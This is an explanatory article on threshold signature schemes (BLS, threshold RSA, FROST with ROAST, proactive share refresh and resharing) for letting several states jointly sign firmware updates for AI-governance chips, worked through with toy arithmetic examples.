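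These are early submissions, and NIST had not yet set deadlines for the full packages, which must include a specification, open-source code and test results. THORChain also plans to replace Paillier with DKLs, Schnorr or both. It is considering protecting each vault with two keys based on different cryptography and requiring both signatures, so that a flaw in one system would not be enough to steal the funds.

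### Chips that accept only ECDSA

States that could choose any signature scheme would have little reason to take on these complications, but chips already in service may accept only ECDSA signatures, and no update can change their boot code. Such a chip would accept a threshold ECDSA signature but reject a FROST signature, however many states had approved the update.

Updatable firmware could contain a Schnorr verifier for later updates, but the states would still need joint control of the ECDSA key, because anyone who held it alone could sign firmware that omits the verifier.

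For chips already in service, the manufacturer holds the private key that matches the chip's root public key. It could split that key among several states, but they would have to trust it, as the dealer, not to have kept a copy. Distributed key generation avoids this problem only for chips whose root key the manufacturer has not yet set. Threshold ECDSA is therefore most useful for future chips that keep an existing ECDSA verifier but receive a new, jointly created root key.

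## Can holders sign without rounds of messages?

Schnorr and ECDSA holders have to exchange messages because every signature needs a nonce that no single holder knows. Shoup (2000) wrote in *Practical Threshold Signatures* that for this reason any threshold scheme using discrete logarithms "appears doomed to be interactive". He built his scheme on RSA, which can sign without a nonce. A year later, *Short Signatures from the Weil Pairing*, by Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, described a counterexample, now called BLS. In the threshold versions of RSA and BLS, each holder that approves an update can send its one message at any time, and anyone can combine k of these messages into a signature.

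### Pairings and BLS

BLS uses two groups. The elements of the first are points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together, so a·P means a copies of the point P added up. The second contains g and the public key PK = g^s, as before. A pairing is a function e that takes one element from each group and lets a multiplier move from one input to the other:

e(a·P, g) = e(P, g^a).

To sign a message m, the signer hashes it to a point H(m) in the first group and multiplies the point by the private key, which gives the signature σ = s·H(m). The chip checks whether

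e(σ, g) = e(H(m), PK).

A correct signature passes because s can move to the other input, where it turns g into PK.

Boneh, Lynn and Shacham mention a simple but insecure pairing that works with the toy key from the earlier examples. Its first group is the numbers on the 11-hour clock, and e(x, y) is y^x. The private key is 9 and the public key is 6. If H(m) is 4, the signature is 9·4 = 36, which is 3 on the clock. The chip checks that 2^3 = 8 matches 6^4 = 1,296, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Anyone can recover the private key by dividing the signature by the hash, since 3/4 on the clock is 9. On a suitable elliptic curve, this division is a discrete logarithm problem.

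### Combining partial signatures

In *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures Based on the Gap-Diffie-Hellman-Group Signature Scheme*, Boldyreva (2003) showed how to divide BLS signing among holders. They create their shares with the unbiased key generation protocol of Gennaro and colleagues, so there is no dealer. To approve m, holder i multiplies H(m) by its share s_i and sends the resulting partial signature, s_i·H(m), to whoever is collecting approvals. The collector multiplies each of k partial signatures by its holder's Lagrange weight and adds the results. The weighted shares add up to s, so the total is s·H(m).

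In the 2-of-3 example, the shares are 1, 4 and 7, and the partial signatures on the hash 4 are 4, 5 and 6. Holders 1 and 3 have weights 7 and 5, and 7·4 + 5·6 = 58, which is 3 on the clock. Holders 1 and 2 have weights 2 and 10, and 2·4 + 10·5 is also 58.

The collector can check each partial signature with the same equation the chip uses, replacing PK with g raised to that holder's share. For holder 3 this value is 13, and 2^6 and 13^4 both leave a remainder of 18. If holder 3 had sent 5 instead of 6, the left side would have been 9 instead of 18. The collector would then discard that partial signature and use another holder's. The other holders would not have to redo anything, because the collector applies the weights only at the end. In FROST, each response already includes a weight, so replacing a holder means starting a new session.

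Partial signatures also show who approved an update, because each one is an ordinary BLS signature under one holder's own value. This evidence is reliable only while fewer than k holders collude. Holders 1 and 3 could redraw the line from their own shares, read off holder 2's share and sign in its name.

### One valid signature per message

The key and the message determine a BLS signature, so each message has exactly one signature under that key, whichever holders take part. The public randomness service drand relies on this property. There is no nonce to store, repeat or predict. If a coordinator claims a partial signature got lost, the holder can safely send the same one again. Sessions can safely overlap because nothing a holder sends depends on the other holders' messages. Restoring a signing machine from an old backup is also safe.

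BLS also prevents a leak that an air gap does not. A sabotaged FROST machine could try many random nonces until one produced a commitment that encoded a few bits of its share, and outsiders could not distinguish that commitment from an honest one. A BLS machine cannot do this because it has only one correct answer to send for each message, and anyone can check it.

The disadvantage of BLS is that approvals don't lapse. Suppose an update needs approval from three of five states, and in March two approve it and the others refuse. Any one of the others can still complete the signature in September, even if the first two have changed their minds. In FROST, by contrast, a holder's response becomes useless once another holder on the list deletes its nonces. States that use BLS should therefore include an expiry date in the file they sign.

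### How secure is BLS?

Boneh, Lynn and Shacham's proof assumes that someone who knows g, g^s and a random point P cannot compute s·P, which is called the computational co-Diffie-Hellman assumption. This is at least as strong as assuming that discrete logarithms are hard, because anyone who could find s could also compute s·P. The proof also treats the hash function as random.

The security proof gives a procedure for using a successful forger to compute s·P. The procedure supplies the forger's hash values and hides P in a small fraction of them. It can sign any message whose hash doesn't contain P, and a forgery on any other message reveals s·P. Because the procedure has no way to predict which message the forger will choose, the guarantee weakens as the number of signatures grows. After ten years of quarterly updates, the forger's chance of success could be about 111 times the chance of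 solving the underlying problem. For the 3.65 trillion licences in Petrie's off-switch example, the factor would be about 10 trillion. A variant that Boneh, Lynn and Shacham mention avoids this loss without lengthening signatures.

Boldyreva's proof for the threshold version covers only attackers who choose in advance which holders to corrupt and who corrupt fewer than half of them. That is enough for a 3-of-5 rule, where two dishonest holders should be unable to forge a signature. A 4-of-5 rule should withstand three dishonest holders, which is more than half, so it needs a different proof.

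BLS avoids the elaborate checks of threshold ECDSA, but the verifier must still confirm that the signature belongs to the correct subgroup of curve points. Otherwise the pairing may be undefined and forgeries may become possible, as Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026) explain in *BLS Signatures*. They list software from two blockchain projects, Chia and Dfinity, that does not seem to make this check.

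The current draft specification of BLS signatures belongs to a cryptography group in the IRTF, the research counterpart of the IETF, which develops internet standards. Version 07 appeared on 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027 unless the group replaces it. Progress has been slow. Version 05 (Boneh, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2022) expired in December 2022, and version 06 did not appear until November 2025. The group plans to publish the specification as an informational document, not a standard. The draft covers ordinary and aggregated signatures but has no protocol for threshold signing.

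### Threshold RSA

An RSA public key consists of a public exponent and a modulus N, the product of two large secret primes. The signer raises the hash of the message to a private exponent, d, and divides by N. The remainder is the signature. The chip raises the signature to the public exponent, divides by N, and checks that the remainder equals the hash.

With the primes 11 and 23, N is 253. Exponents in this example wrap around at 55, so a public exponent of 7 matches a private exponent of 8, because 7·8 = 56, which is one more than 55. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4^8 = 65,536 is divided by 253, which is 9. The chip computes 9^7 and divides by 253, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash.

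In Shoup's scheme, a trusted dealer splits d into shares using a random polynomial. With the line 8 + 5x, the three shares are 13, 18 and 23. Each holder raises the hash, here 4, to the power of its share and sends the remainder. Holder 1 computes 4^13 and sends 108, and holder 3 computes 4^23 and sends 119.

The Lagrange weights for holders 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2. To divide by 2, the collector would have to know that exponents wrap around at 55, and anyone who knows this can work out the primes. Shoup avoids the division by multiplying the weights by 3·2·1 = 6, which makes them 9 and −3. The collector computes 108^9·119^−3 and gets 141, the sixth power of the signature. The chip checks that the signature's seventh power is the hash, 4. Dividing the seventh power by the sixth gives the signature, 9, since 4/141 is 9 when numbers wrap around at 253.

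The full scheme has some additional factors, and the last step takes slightly more work with other exponents. That step works whenever the public exponent is a prime larger than the number of holders, as the usual choice, 65,537, is. A chip with an ordinary RSA verifier accepts the result. If the chip uses RSA-PSS, a format that mixes a random value into the hash, all the holders must use the same value, but the manufacturer can choose it and send it with the file.

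RSA has no pairing to expose a bad partial signature, so each holder attaches a proof that it used its real share. The proof resembles a Schnorr signature and uses a nonce, but here a holder can safely derive the nonce from its share and the message because nothing in the proof depends on the other holders.

Shoup proved that a valid signature from the basic scheme requires the approval of at least one honest holder. This guarantee is level 0 on Bellare and colleagues' scale. In his second version, the number of honest holders who approve must be at least the signing threshold minus the number of dishonest holders, but this version needs a further assumption.

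### Creating the RSA key

Shoup's dealer knows the whole private key, so the earlier objections to dealers apply. *RSA Threshold Signatures*, the documentation for a software library that implements his scheme, also assumes a trusted dealer.

If there is no dealer, the holders have to create N without anyone learning its factors. They can each contribute to two secret sums, multiply the sums jointly, and test whether both are prime. For a 3,072-bit modulus, about one in 530 odd numbers of the right size is prime. A single person can search for one prime at a time and needs about a thousand tests. A group that can test only the product needs both sums to be prime at once, which happens in about one attempt in 280,000. Discarding multiples of small primes early makes the search much shorter, but it still takes too many messages for couriers, so the holders would have to connect their machines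 to each other to create the key.

Shoup's scheme also requires safe primes, which are rarer still. Damgård and Koprowski's *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* removes both this requirement and the dealer, and signing is as efficient as in Shoup's scheme. The new scheme needs a new assumption to guarantee that dishonest holders can't block a signature, but not to protect against forgery.

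### Five ministries, five days

Suppose five ministries share a 3-of-5 key across separate air-gapped machines. They all receive an update over the weekend, and one ministry approves it each day from Monday to Friday, in an unpredictable order. A courier takes a day to reach the manufacturer, which combines the results.

With BLS, each ministry sends a partial signature on the day it approves the update. The one sent on Wednesday arrives on Thursday, and the manufacturer can then finish the signature. It needs the remaining two partial signatures only if an earlier one was faulty. RSA has the same timetable but longer messages.

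With FROST, the ministries have already sent their nonce commitments, but a ministry can't respond until it knows who else is on the list of signers. If the manufacturer waits to see which three ministries approve first, it finds out on Thursday. Its requests arrive on Friday, and the responses come back on Saturday. It could instead guess which three will approve first and send the list with the update. But there are ten possible groups of three, and after a wrong guess it would have to wait for a slower ministry or start again.

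The manufacturer could also send out all ten lists at the start. Each ministry is on six of them, so when it approves, it uses six stored nonce pairs and sends six responses. Wednesday's approval completes one of the lists, and the signature is ready on Thursday. This is manageable for five ministries, but under an 11-of-21 rule each holder would be on 184,756 lists.

The sizes below assume a 3,072-bit RSA key and the version of BLS with short signatures.

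| Method | Secrets each ministry stores | What it sends | Signature ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 32-byte share | 48 bytes | Thursday |
| RSA | 384-byte share | About 820 bytes, including the proof | Thursday |
| FROST, one list after three approvals | 32-byte share, 64 bytes of nonces | 64 bytes in advance, notice of approval, then 32 bytes if chosen | Saturday |
| FROST, ten lists with the update | 32-byte share, 384 bytes of nonces | 384 bytes in advance, then 192 bytes | Thursday |

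For a group this small, BLS is no faster than FROST with nonces prepared in advance. The main advantage of BLS is that the ministries have no nonces to protect between updates.

### Quantum computers and existing chips

A large quantum computer would break BLS and RSA, as it would FROST. Brandão and Peralta report that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035 unless they are combined with a quantum-resistant one.

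BLS also requires a verifier that few chips have, since pairings are rare in chip hardware and NIST's standards do not specify them. A manufacturer would have to build BLS verification into the boot code of a new chip. Threshold RSA works with chips that already verify RSA signatures, but for a chip already in service, the manufacturer would have to act as the dealer, as with ECDSA.

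## What happens when a holder stalls or cheats?

A FROST session produces no signature unless every chosen holder answers correctly. A holder can send a wrong response, stay silent, or openly refuse to approve the update. The others can prove that a response is wrong, and an open refusal needs no proof. Silence is harder to blame on the holder, so a state that wanted to cause delay without being held responsible would probably choose it.

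### Wrong answers, refusals and silence

The coordinator can find a wrong response with the separate tests described earlier, if it knows who sent each message. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding the holder who sent the wrong response from later sessions.

States would also need evidence that convinces the other holders, because the coordinator may be lying. It could send holder 3 one list of commitments and show everyone else a different one. Holder 3's honest response to the first list would then fail the test for the second. The coordinator should sign each request, and each holder should sign its response together with the request it received, so that anyone can repeat the test and see who cheated.

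A k-of-n rule gives each holder the right to vote no, so an open refusal is not a fault. A prompt refusal helps the other holders, because the coordinator can immediately ask one of them instead.

If the coordinator has heard nothing from holder 3 by Friday, it can't tell whether holder 3 will never answer or answered on Monday and the message is still in transit. The coordinator has seen the same thing in both cases, so any rule that accuses a stalling holder will also accuse an honest one whose message is delayed. Shoup concludes in *The many faces of Schnorr* that identifying the holder responsible for a failure makes sense only if messages arrive within a known time.

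States could agree that silence after a certain date counts as a refusal. That rule would settle what to do next, but it would not show whether the silence was deliberate. Even with a perfect network, a state could blame its delay on the time officials need to examine an update. *ROAST*, by Ruffing, Jin and Nick, illustrates the problem with a story about a council whose members may take as long as they like to check a bill. Some sit in front of it for hours pretending to read, and the secretary cannot tell whether they will ever sign.

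### How many faulty holders can a group withstand?

Identifiable abort means that a failed session reveals who misbehaved. Robustness is stronger and means that if at least k honest holders want to sign, they get a signature whatever the others do. FROST can identify a holder that sends a wrong response, but it isn't robust.

Forging a signature takes k of the n holders, and blocking one takes n − k + 1, so a group can withstand f faulty holders only if k is between f + 1 and n − f. The group therefore needs at least 2f + 1 holders. For example, a group of five can withstand two faulty holders only if the threshold is exactly three. Holders that are merely offline affect only the upper limit, because they can't help forge a signature.

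These are the limits the threshold rule allows, but a protocol may achieve less. Suppose each of five holders is available 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Who has to be available | Chance of completing the session |
|---|---|
| Any three of the five | 99.1% |
| Any four of the five | 91.9% |
| Three holders named in advance | 72.9% |
| All five | 59.0% |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, enough holders are nearly always available to sign. But a FROST coordinator has to name its three before it knows whether they will respond, so more than a quarter of its sessions fail, or about one a year with four updates a year. If any three available holders could sign, the group would fail about once in 29 years. These figures assume that outages are independent, but a war or a large cyberattack could cut off several capitals at once.

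A disadvantage of Komlo and Goldberg's *Arctic*, the stateless scheme mentioned earlier, is that it requires 2f + 1 holders to take part in each signature to withstand f dishonest ones. A group of five that wanted protection against two would need all five every time. Arctic also can't identify a cheat unless 3f + 1 holders take part, which would be seven in this example.

### ROAST

Blockstream, a bitcoin company, faced this problem with its Liquid network, where 11 of 15 federation members must sign each withdrawal. The signing software runs automatically, and a single offline member can stall a FROST session. The company's researchers and their academic colleagues designed ROAST, which runs FROST several times in a way that guarantees a result. Ruffing (2022), in *ROAST*, a talk on the protocol, describes these steps:

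1. Each holder sends the coordinator a pair of nonce commitments, and the coordinator adds the holder to a list of responsive holders.
2. As soon as the list has k names, the coordinator opens a FROST session with those holders and takes them off the list.
3. Each holder sends its response, along with new commitments for a possible later session. If the response is valid, the coordinator puts the holder back on the list. Otherwise it excludes the holder.
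4. Whenever the list has k names again, the coordinator opens another session. It leaves the unfinished sessions open and stops when one of them is complete.

A holder that owes a response stays off the list until it answers, so it can hold up only one session. If n − k holders are faulty, they can hold up at most n − k sessions. The k honest holders always answer eventually and return to the list, so the coordinator can open another session. It needs at most n − k + 1 sessions to produce a signature.

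In a bad case for a 3-of-5 group, holders 4 and 5 never respond. Couriers take a day each way, and the coordinator already has everyone's first commitments.

| Day | Holders in the new session | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 respond by day 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 respond by day 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | All respond by day 6 |

The signature is ready on day 6, compared with day 2 if nobody stalls. The coordinator could have saved two days by choosing holders 1, 2 and 3 on day 2, since 1 and 2 had just proved reliable. Without ROAST, the coordinator might wait a week for each silent holder before trying a new group, and two stalling holders would delay the signature until day 16.

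With five states, the coordinator can get a signature even faster by opening sessions for all ten possible groups of three at the start, as described in the previous section. The signature then arrives on day 2, whoever stalls. But this is impractical for larger groups. An 11-of-15 rule would require 1,365 sessions, while ROAST needs at most five. A 67-of-100 rule would require about 3 × 10^26, while ROAST needs at most 34.

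ROAST also works with other schemes, but they must meet three conditions listed in Monash University's abstract of Ruffing's talk, *ROAST*. A scheme must have one preparatory round and one signing round, identify holders who cheat, and remain unforgeable when signing sessions overlap. The last condition rules out the simpler protocols that the ROS attack breaks. In 2022 Ruffing knew of no threshold ECDSA scheme that met all three conditions. BLS meets them but gains nothing from ROAST, because late contributions do no harm in BLS.

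### How fast is ROAST?

Ruffing's team tested an unoptimized Python version with the coordinator in San Francisco and all the signers on one server in Munich. A round trip between the two cities took 158 milliseconds. The faulty signers sent their first commitments and then crashed, without coordinating. In a 67-of-100 group with 33 crashes, the honest signers produced a signature in about three seconds. The time hardly rose with the number of crashes, because the coordinator's list soon filled with the signers that answered fastest.

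Attackers who coordinate can do more damage. In *ROAST*, another talk from 2022, Ruffing reports a test in which the crashing signers tried to disrupt as many sessions as possible. Signing took about one second for an 11-of-15 group and seven seconds for a 67-of-100 group. These times are plausible because the protocol can need up to 2(n − k) + 3 message delays. For the larger group that is 69 delays, or a little over five seconds on the network used.

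The second talk gives 0.7 seconds for uncoordinated crashes in the 67-of-100 group, but the first talk and *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) both give three seconds. Either figure is short enough for updates, because people would take far longer to read the code than the protocol would take to run.

### Sharing the nonce as well as the key

Other robust schemes work without naming the signers in advance. The holders create each nonce with a distributed key generation protocol, so they have shares of both the nonce and the key. Any k of them can then complete the signature.

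In the 2-of-3 example, the key shares are 1, 4 and 7. Suppose the nonce is 5 and its line is 5 + 2x, so the holders' nonce shares are 7, 9 and 0 on the 11-hour clock. If c is 4, each holder adds four times its key share to its nonce share, and the responses are 0, 3 and 6. When holders 1 and 3 respond, their weights are 7 and 5, and the result is 7·0 + 5·6 = 30, which is 8 on the clock. When holders 1 and 2 respond, their weights are 2 and 10, and the result is 2·0 + 10·3, which is also 30. If holder 3 goes silent, the coordinator uses holder 2's response instead.

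Creating a nonce this way takes extra rounds. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the holders must also agree on whose contributions to include, which is possible only if fewer than a third of the holders are faulty. *HARTS* (Bacho, Loss and colleagues, 2024) compares several schemes with its own. The table applies the paper's figures to five holders.

| Scheme | Faulty holders out of five it can finish without | Data per signature grows with | Rounds |
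|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | None of those chosen | n² | 2 |
| ROAST, 3-of-5 rule | 2 | Up to n⁴ | More for larger groups |
| SPRINT | 1 | n² | 3 broadcasts |
| HARTS | 1 | Slightly more than n² | Constant |

Bacho and colleagues dispute the ROAST figure. They write that ROAST has a weaker kind of robustness and doesn't guarantee a signature once a third of the holders are corrupt. They probably disagree because Ruffing assumes that the holders have already agreed on the message, and promises only that the coordinator will obtain a signature. His assumption seems reasonable for governments, which would agree on an update through diplomacy before signing.

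SPRINT also suits small groups poorly because it ties the signing threshold to the number of dishonest holders it can withstand. With five holders, it would offer only a 2-of-5 rule. HARTS allows higher thresholds. According to Shoup, SPRINT is secure only if the holders limit how many nonces they prepare in advance, because preparing more makes the overlapping-session attacks possible again. He shows that FROST's second nonce removes this limit.

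These schemes save work by creating nonces in large batches, which is of little use for four updates a year but could suit a licensing service. Shoup (2026), in *AHAB*, estimates that 49 holders, up to 16 of them dishonest, could produce 100,000 signatures a second over a fast network, but has not reported a measured deployment at that speed. The estimate is over four times the load of Petrie's licences for individual security blocks. AHAB also identifies and removes holders that actively disrupt a batch, so they can't keep slowing the service down.

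### When the coordinator withholds messages

A dishonest coordinator can stop an update by never sending a request, by discarding a valid response and claiming that the holder was silent, or by finishing the signature and keeping it secret. If the current update were about to expire, the coordinator could deliver the new one only to its own country's data centres and let everyone else's chips lock.

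Sending every response to all the holders prevents this last trick, because any of them can then compute the signature. The holders can also do without a coordinator, but a holder who sends different commitments to different recipients can still spoil the signature. Connolly and colleagues therefore suggest authenticating the messages so that the others can identify the cheater.

To keep ROAST's guarantee without relying on one coordinator, Ruffing proposes that n − k + 1 of the holders each coordinate a full run of the protocol at the same time. At most n − k holders are faulty, so at least one coordinator is honest, and its run will succeed. For a 3-of-5 group, this means three coordinators and three times as many messages. Each holder must use separate nonces for every run. The runs may produce different signatures, but all are valid for the same update.

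### Signing before the deadline

Because flexHEG chips lock when their update expires, a delay in signing the next one can stop machines everywhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest firmware might last only one month instead of three so that developers can fix faults quickly, but a shorter lifetime also leaves less time to deal with a holder who stalls.

If data centres need 14 days to test and install an update, and two holders in a 3-of-5 group stall, then with the courier times above the holders have to start signing by the following days of the current update's life.

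| Method | Signing time | Latest start, 90-day update | Latest start, 30-day update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten groups at once | 2 days | Day 74 | Day 14 |
| ROAST, bad case | 6 days | Day 70 | Day 10 |
| One group at a time, waiting a week for silent holders | 16 days | Day 60 | Day 0 |

With one-month lifetimes, the last method would require the next update to be ready on the day the current one takes effect.

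None of these methods helps if new rules need every approver's signature, because a single holder can then stall until the chips lock. Aarne and Petrie's rule that a majority can extend the current update keeps the machines running. With five approvers who are each available 90 per cent of the time, all five can sign new rules on 59 per cent of days, but at least three can sign an extension on 99.1 per cent.

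An extension doesn't help when the current firmware has a security fault, because it keeps the faulty version running. The holders also have to see the patch before they approve it, and comparing it with the old firmware may show them how to exploit the fault. A holder could then claim to need more time to review the patch while using the fault to escape the rules on its own chips.

For urgent patches, the group could keep the normal threshold and have reviewers on call in every capital, with nonce commitments already exchanged. This would be safer than creating a second key with a lower threshold. Unless the chip limited what an urgent patch may alter, firmware signed with the second key could contain anything, including a change to the rules, so the lower threshold would in practice apply to every update.

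## How are shares renewed and holders replaced?

A signing session ends within weeks, but a root key has to last as long as the chips that store it. During that time, an intelligence agency could steal one holder's share this year, another next year and a third the year after. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it could then sign any firmware, even if it never had access to more than one machine at a time. Governments may also leave or join the agreement. Holders can deal with both problems by replacing their shares while keeping the same key, which requires no change to the chips.

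### An attacker who moves around

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models a virus that infects only a limited fraction of a network's machines at any moment, but moves around and may eventually infect all of them. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applies this idea to shared keys. Time is divided into periods, and the holders replace all their shares at the start of each one. Shares from different periods can't be combined, so a thief has to steal k of them within a single period. In the paper's example, a key has to last five years, and refreshing the shares weekly cuts the thief's time from five years to one week.

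Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each quarter of getting each holder's share, independently of the others. In a 3-of-5 group that never refreshes its shares, the attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of collecting three within ten years. If the group refreshes its shares every quarter, that chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

This assumes that the holders remove the attacker from their machines between periods. An attacker inside a machine during the refresh sees both the old share and the new one, so Herzberg and colleagues count that holder as compromised in both periods.

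### Refreshing the toy key

In the 2-of-3 example, the key is 9 and the shares 1, 4 and 7 lie on the line 9 + 3x. To refresh them, each holder picks a random line whose height at x = 0 is zero and privately sends every other holder one value from that line. Each holder then adds the two values it received, and one from its own line, to its old share.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
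| Old share | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| From holder 1 (6x) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| From holder 2 (7x) | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| From holder 3 (2x) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New share (the sum) | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The three lines add up to 15x, which is 4x on the 11-hour clock. Adding 4x to the old line puts the new shares on 9 + 7x, which has the same height at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 have weights 2 and 10, so their new shares give 2·5 + 10·1 = 20, which is still 9 on the clock. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 1, with holder 2's new share, also 1, gets 2·1 + 10·1 = 12, which is 1 instead of 9.

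A dishonest holder could ruin the key by choosing a line that is not zero at x = 0. If holder 2 used 1 + 7x, the new shares would belong to the key 10, and no chip would accept the signatures. The holders therefore publish commitments to their coefficients, as they do in key generation. For the line 7x, holder 2 publishes 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23. Holder 3 received 10 from holder 2 and checks that 2^10 and 13^3 leave the same remainder, which is 12. The check has no term for a constant, so a line with a nonzero constant fails it. If a holder cheats, the others leave its line out of the sum.

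Herzberg and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the holders are dishonest. That assumption allows for two dishonest holders out of five, which a 3-of-5 rule should withstand, but not three, which a 4-of-5 rule should withstand. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) describes a scheme for when most holders are dishonest.

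The holders also have to replace the long-term keys they use to encrypt and sign messages to each other. Otherwise, a thief who copied holder 1's keys last year could impersonate it during the refresh and receive its new share. In Herzberg and colleagues' protocol, each holder signs its new public key with its previous private key. If the thief signs a new key this way too, the others see two different keys with valid signatures from holder 1, which proves that someone has broken into its machine.

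Finally, each holder erases its old share and everything it received. If holder 1 kept the values 6, 7 and 2, a later thief could subtract them from the new share, 5, and recover the old share, 1.

A refresh takes two days if couriers travel directly between the sites and nobody complains. They deliver the values and commitments on the first day and the holders' confirmations on the second. The protocol relies on a common clock, but *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, gives a version that doesn't depend on timing.

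Holders should finish or abandon all signing sessions before they refresh, because contributions from old and new shares do not combine. This is useful in BLS because two partial signatures from March can't be completed with a third from September if the group refreshed in between, unless the third holder kept its old share.

### Restoring a lost share

Shares can be lost when an attacker destroys them or a machine fails. Suppose holder 3 loses its new share, 8. If holders 1 and 2 sent their shares to holder 3, it could recompute its own share, but it could also compute the key.

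Herzberg and colleagues avoid this with random lines that are zero at x = 3. Holder 1 picks x − 3, which modulo 11 is 9 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 2. Holder 2 picks 4x − 12, which is 3 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2. Holder 1 sends 10 to holder 2, and holder 2 sends 3 to holder 1. Each then adds the two values for its own position to its share, so holder 1 has 5 + 9 + 3 = 17, which is 6, and holder 2 has 1 + 10 + 7 = 18, which is 7. They send these results to holder 3. The line that is 6 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2 reaches 8 at x = 3, which is the lost share, but holder 3 cannot work out the shares 5 and 1 from the 6 and the 7.

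An attacker may also alter a share without anyone noticing until the group needs it. To catch this, each holder keeps a list of g raised to every holder's share, and the holders regularly compare their lists. They treat the majority's list as correct, and a holder that reports a different value for its own share must have that share restored.

### Passing the key to a new group

A refresh keeps the same holders and threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997) wanted to change both in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*. One of their examples is the United Nations, because an organization that decides by majority would need a higher threshold as it admitted more members.

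Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows why it is unsafe for each departing holder to give its share to a successor, even if the departing holders keep no copies. Suppose a key requires three of five shares, and an attacker controls two holders in the old group and two in the new one. If one of those two new holders received its share from an honest predecessor, the attacker has three different shares and can compute the key.

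Desmedt and Jajodia instead have each old holder divide its share among the newcomers. Suppose holders 1 and 3 want to pass the refreshed toy key to a 3-of-4 group, A to D. Their weights are 7 and 5, so their weighted shares are 7·5 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11, and 5·8 = 40, which is 7. These add up to the key, 9. Each old holder hides its weighted share in a random polynomial with three coefficients, since the new threshold is three, and sends each newcomer one value of that polynomial. Each newcomer adds the values it receives to get its new share.

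| | A (x = 1) | B (x = 2) | C (x = 3) | D (x = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 (2 + x + 3x²) | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| From holder 3 (7 + 2x + 9x²) | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| New share (the sum) | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A, B and C have weights 3, 8 and 1, and 3·2 + 8·8 + 1·5 = 75, which is 9 modulo 11. The private key is the same, so the public key in the chip is still 6.

The newcomers have to check that the old holders divided their real shares. Desmedt and Jajodia expected ordinary commitments to be enough, but Wong and Wing (2001) showed in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* that they are not. Commitments prove that holder 3's values lie on one curve, but the curve could start from any number. The newcomers therefore multiply the commitments to the starting values and compare the product with the public key. Modulo 23, these commitments are 2^2 = 4 and 2^7 = 13, and their product, 52, reduces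 to 6, which matches the public key. If holder 3 had started from 8 instead of 7, the result would have been 12.

In Wong and Wing's protocol, the newcomers get the public key from the old holders, who may lie about it. With chips, the newcomers could read the key from the hardware instead. If the shares don't match the public key, the newcomers still can't tell which old holder cheated, so they may have to try one set of old holders after another. By the formula in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes*, a 3-of-5 group with two cheats could cause nine failed attempts before the tenth succeeded. A record of g raised to each old share, signed by all the old holders, would let the newcomers test each old holder separately.

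The same paper proves that a thief who has shares from both the old and new groups, but is one short of the threshold in each group, can't combine them to find the key. But it assumes that all the newcomers are honest, and any of them can stop the handover by rejecting its share.

Resharing works equally well for Schnorr, ECDSA and BLS keys. RSA is more awkward because the holders must not know the number at which exponents wrap around. Without it, they can't reduce their shares to a fixed size, so the shares get longer with each resharing.

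### What later protocols add

Membership changes far more often in a blockchain network than it would in a treaty. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol for this setting that sends less data than earlier ones. If no holder fails, the data posted to the blockchain grows in proportion to n, and the data sent directly between holders in proportion to n². The protocol uses polynomials in two variables so that a group can change its threshold efficiently. It can then raise the threshold during a handover, when an attacker might control holders in both the old and new groups. Its developers say the code is 2,300 times as efficient as previous schemes, but describe it as an academic prototype not meant for deployment.

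*Long Live The Honey Badger* (Yurek, Xiang and colleagues) says that existing protocols for groups whose members change don't handle faults gracefully, and presents one that needs no timing assumptions. For five states, tolerating faults matters more than efficiency, because otherwise one stalling state could hold up every change of membership.

States that choose a scheme from NIST's current process may have to add share renewal and holder replacement themselves. Brandão and Peralta require teams to discuss how their schemes could recover from an attacker who moves from one holder to another, but do not require them to include a recovery protocol.

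### When a refresh stops halfway

Suppose holder 3 sends holder 1 a correct value during the toy refresh and holder 2 a wrong one. Holder 1 finishes and replaces its share with 5. Holder 2 notices the error, stops and keeps its old share, 4. Together they now get 2·5 + 10·4 = 50, which is 6 modulo 11 instead of 9, so they can't sign without holder 3. Holder 3 knows both its old and new shares, so it can sign with either holder. This gives it a veto, as in the failed key generation described earlier.

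*Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2020) reports a sabotage attack of this type, named "Forget-and-Forgive", on the resharing protocol in production code for threshold ECDSA. The usual fix is a final round in which all holders confirm success before anyone deletes an old share.

That round fails if a dishonest holder can confirm success to some holders and report failure to others. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* describes such an attack on resharing in GG18. In its example, holders A to D have a threshold of three and want to add E. D tells A and B that the resharing succeeded, but tells C and E that it failed. A and B switch to their new shares, C keeps its old one and E discards what it received. The four honest holders then have no three compatible shares, so they need D for every signature.

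In *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues call the missing property unanimous erasure, which roughly means that either all honest holders move to the new shares or none do. Their work also covers holders that are offline during a refresh and catch up later, which would suit air-gapped machines.

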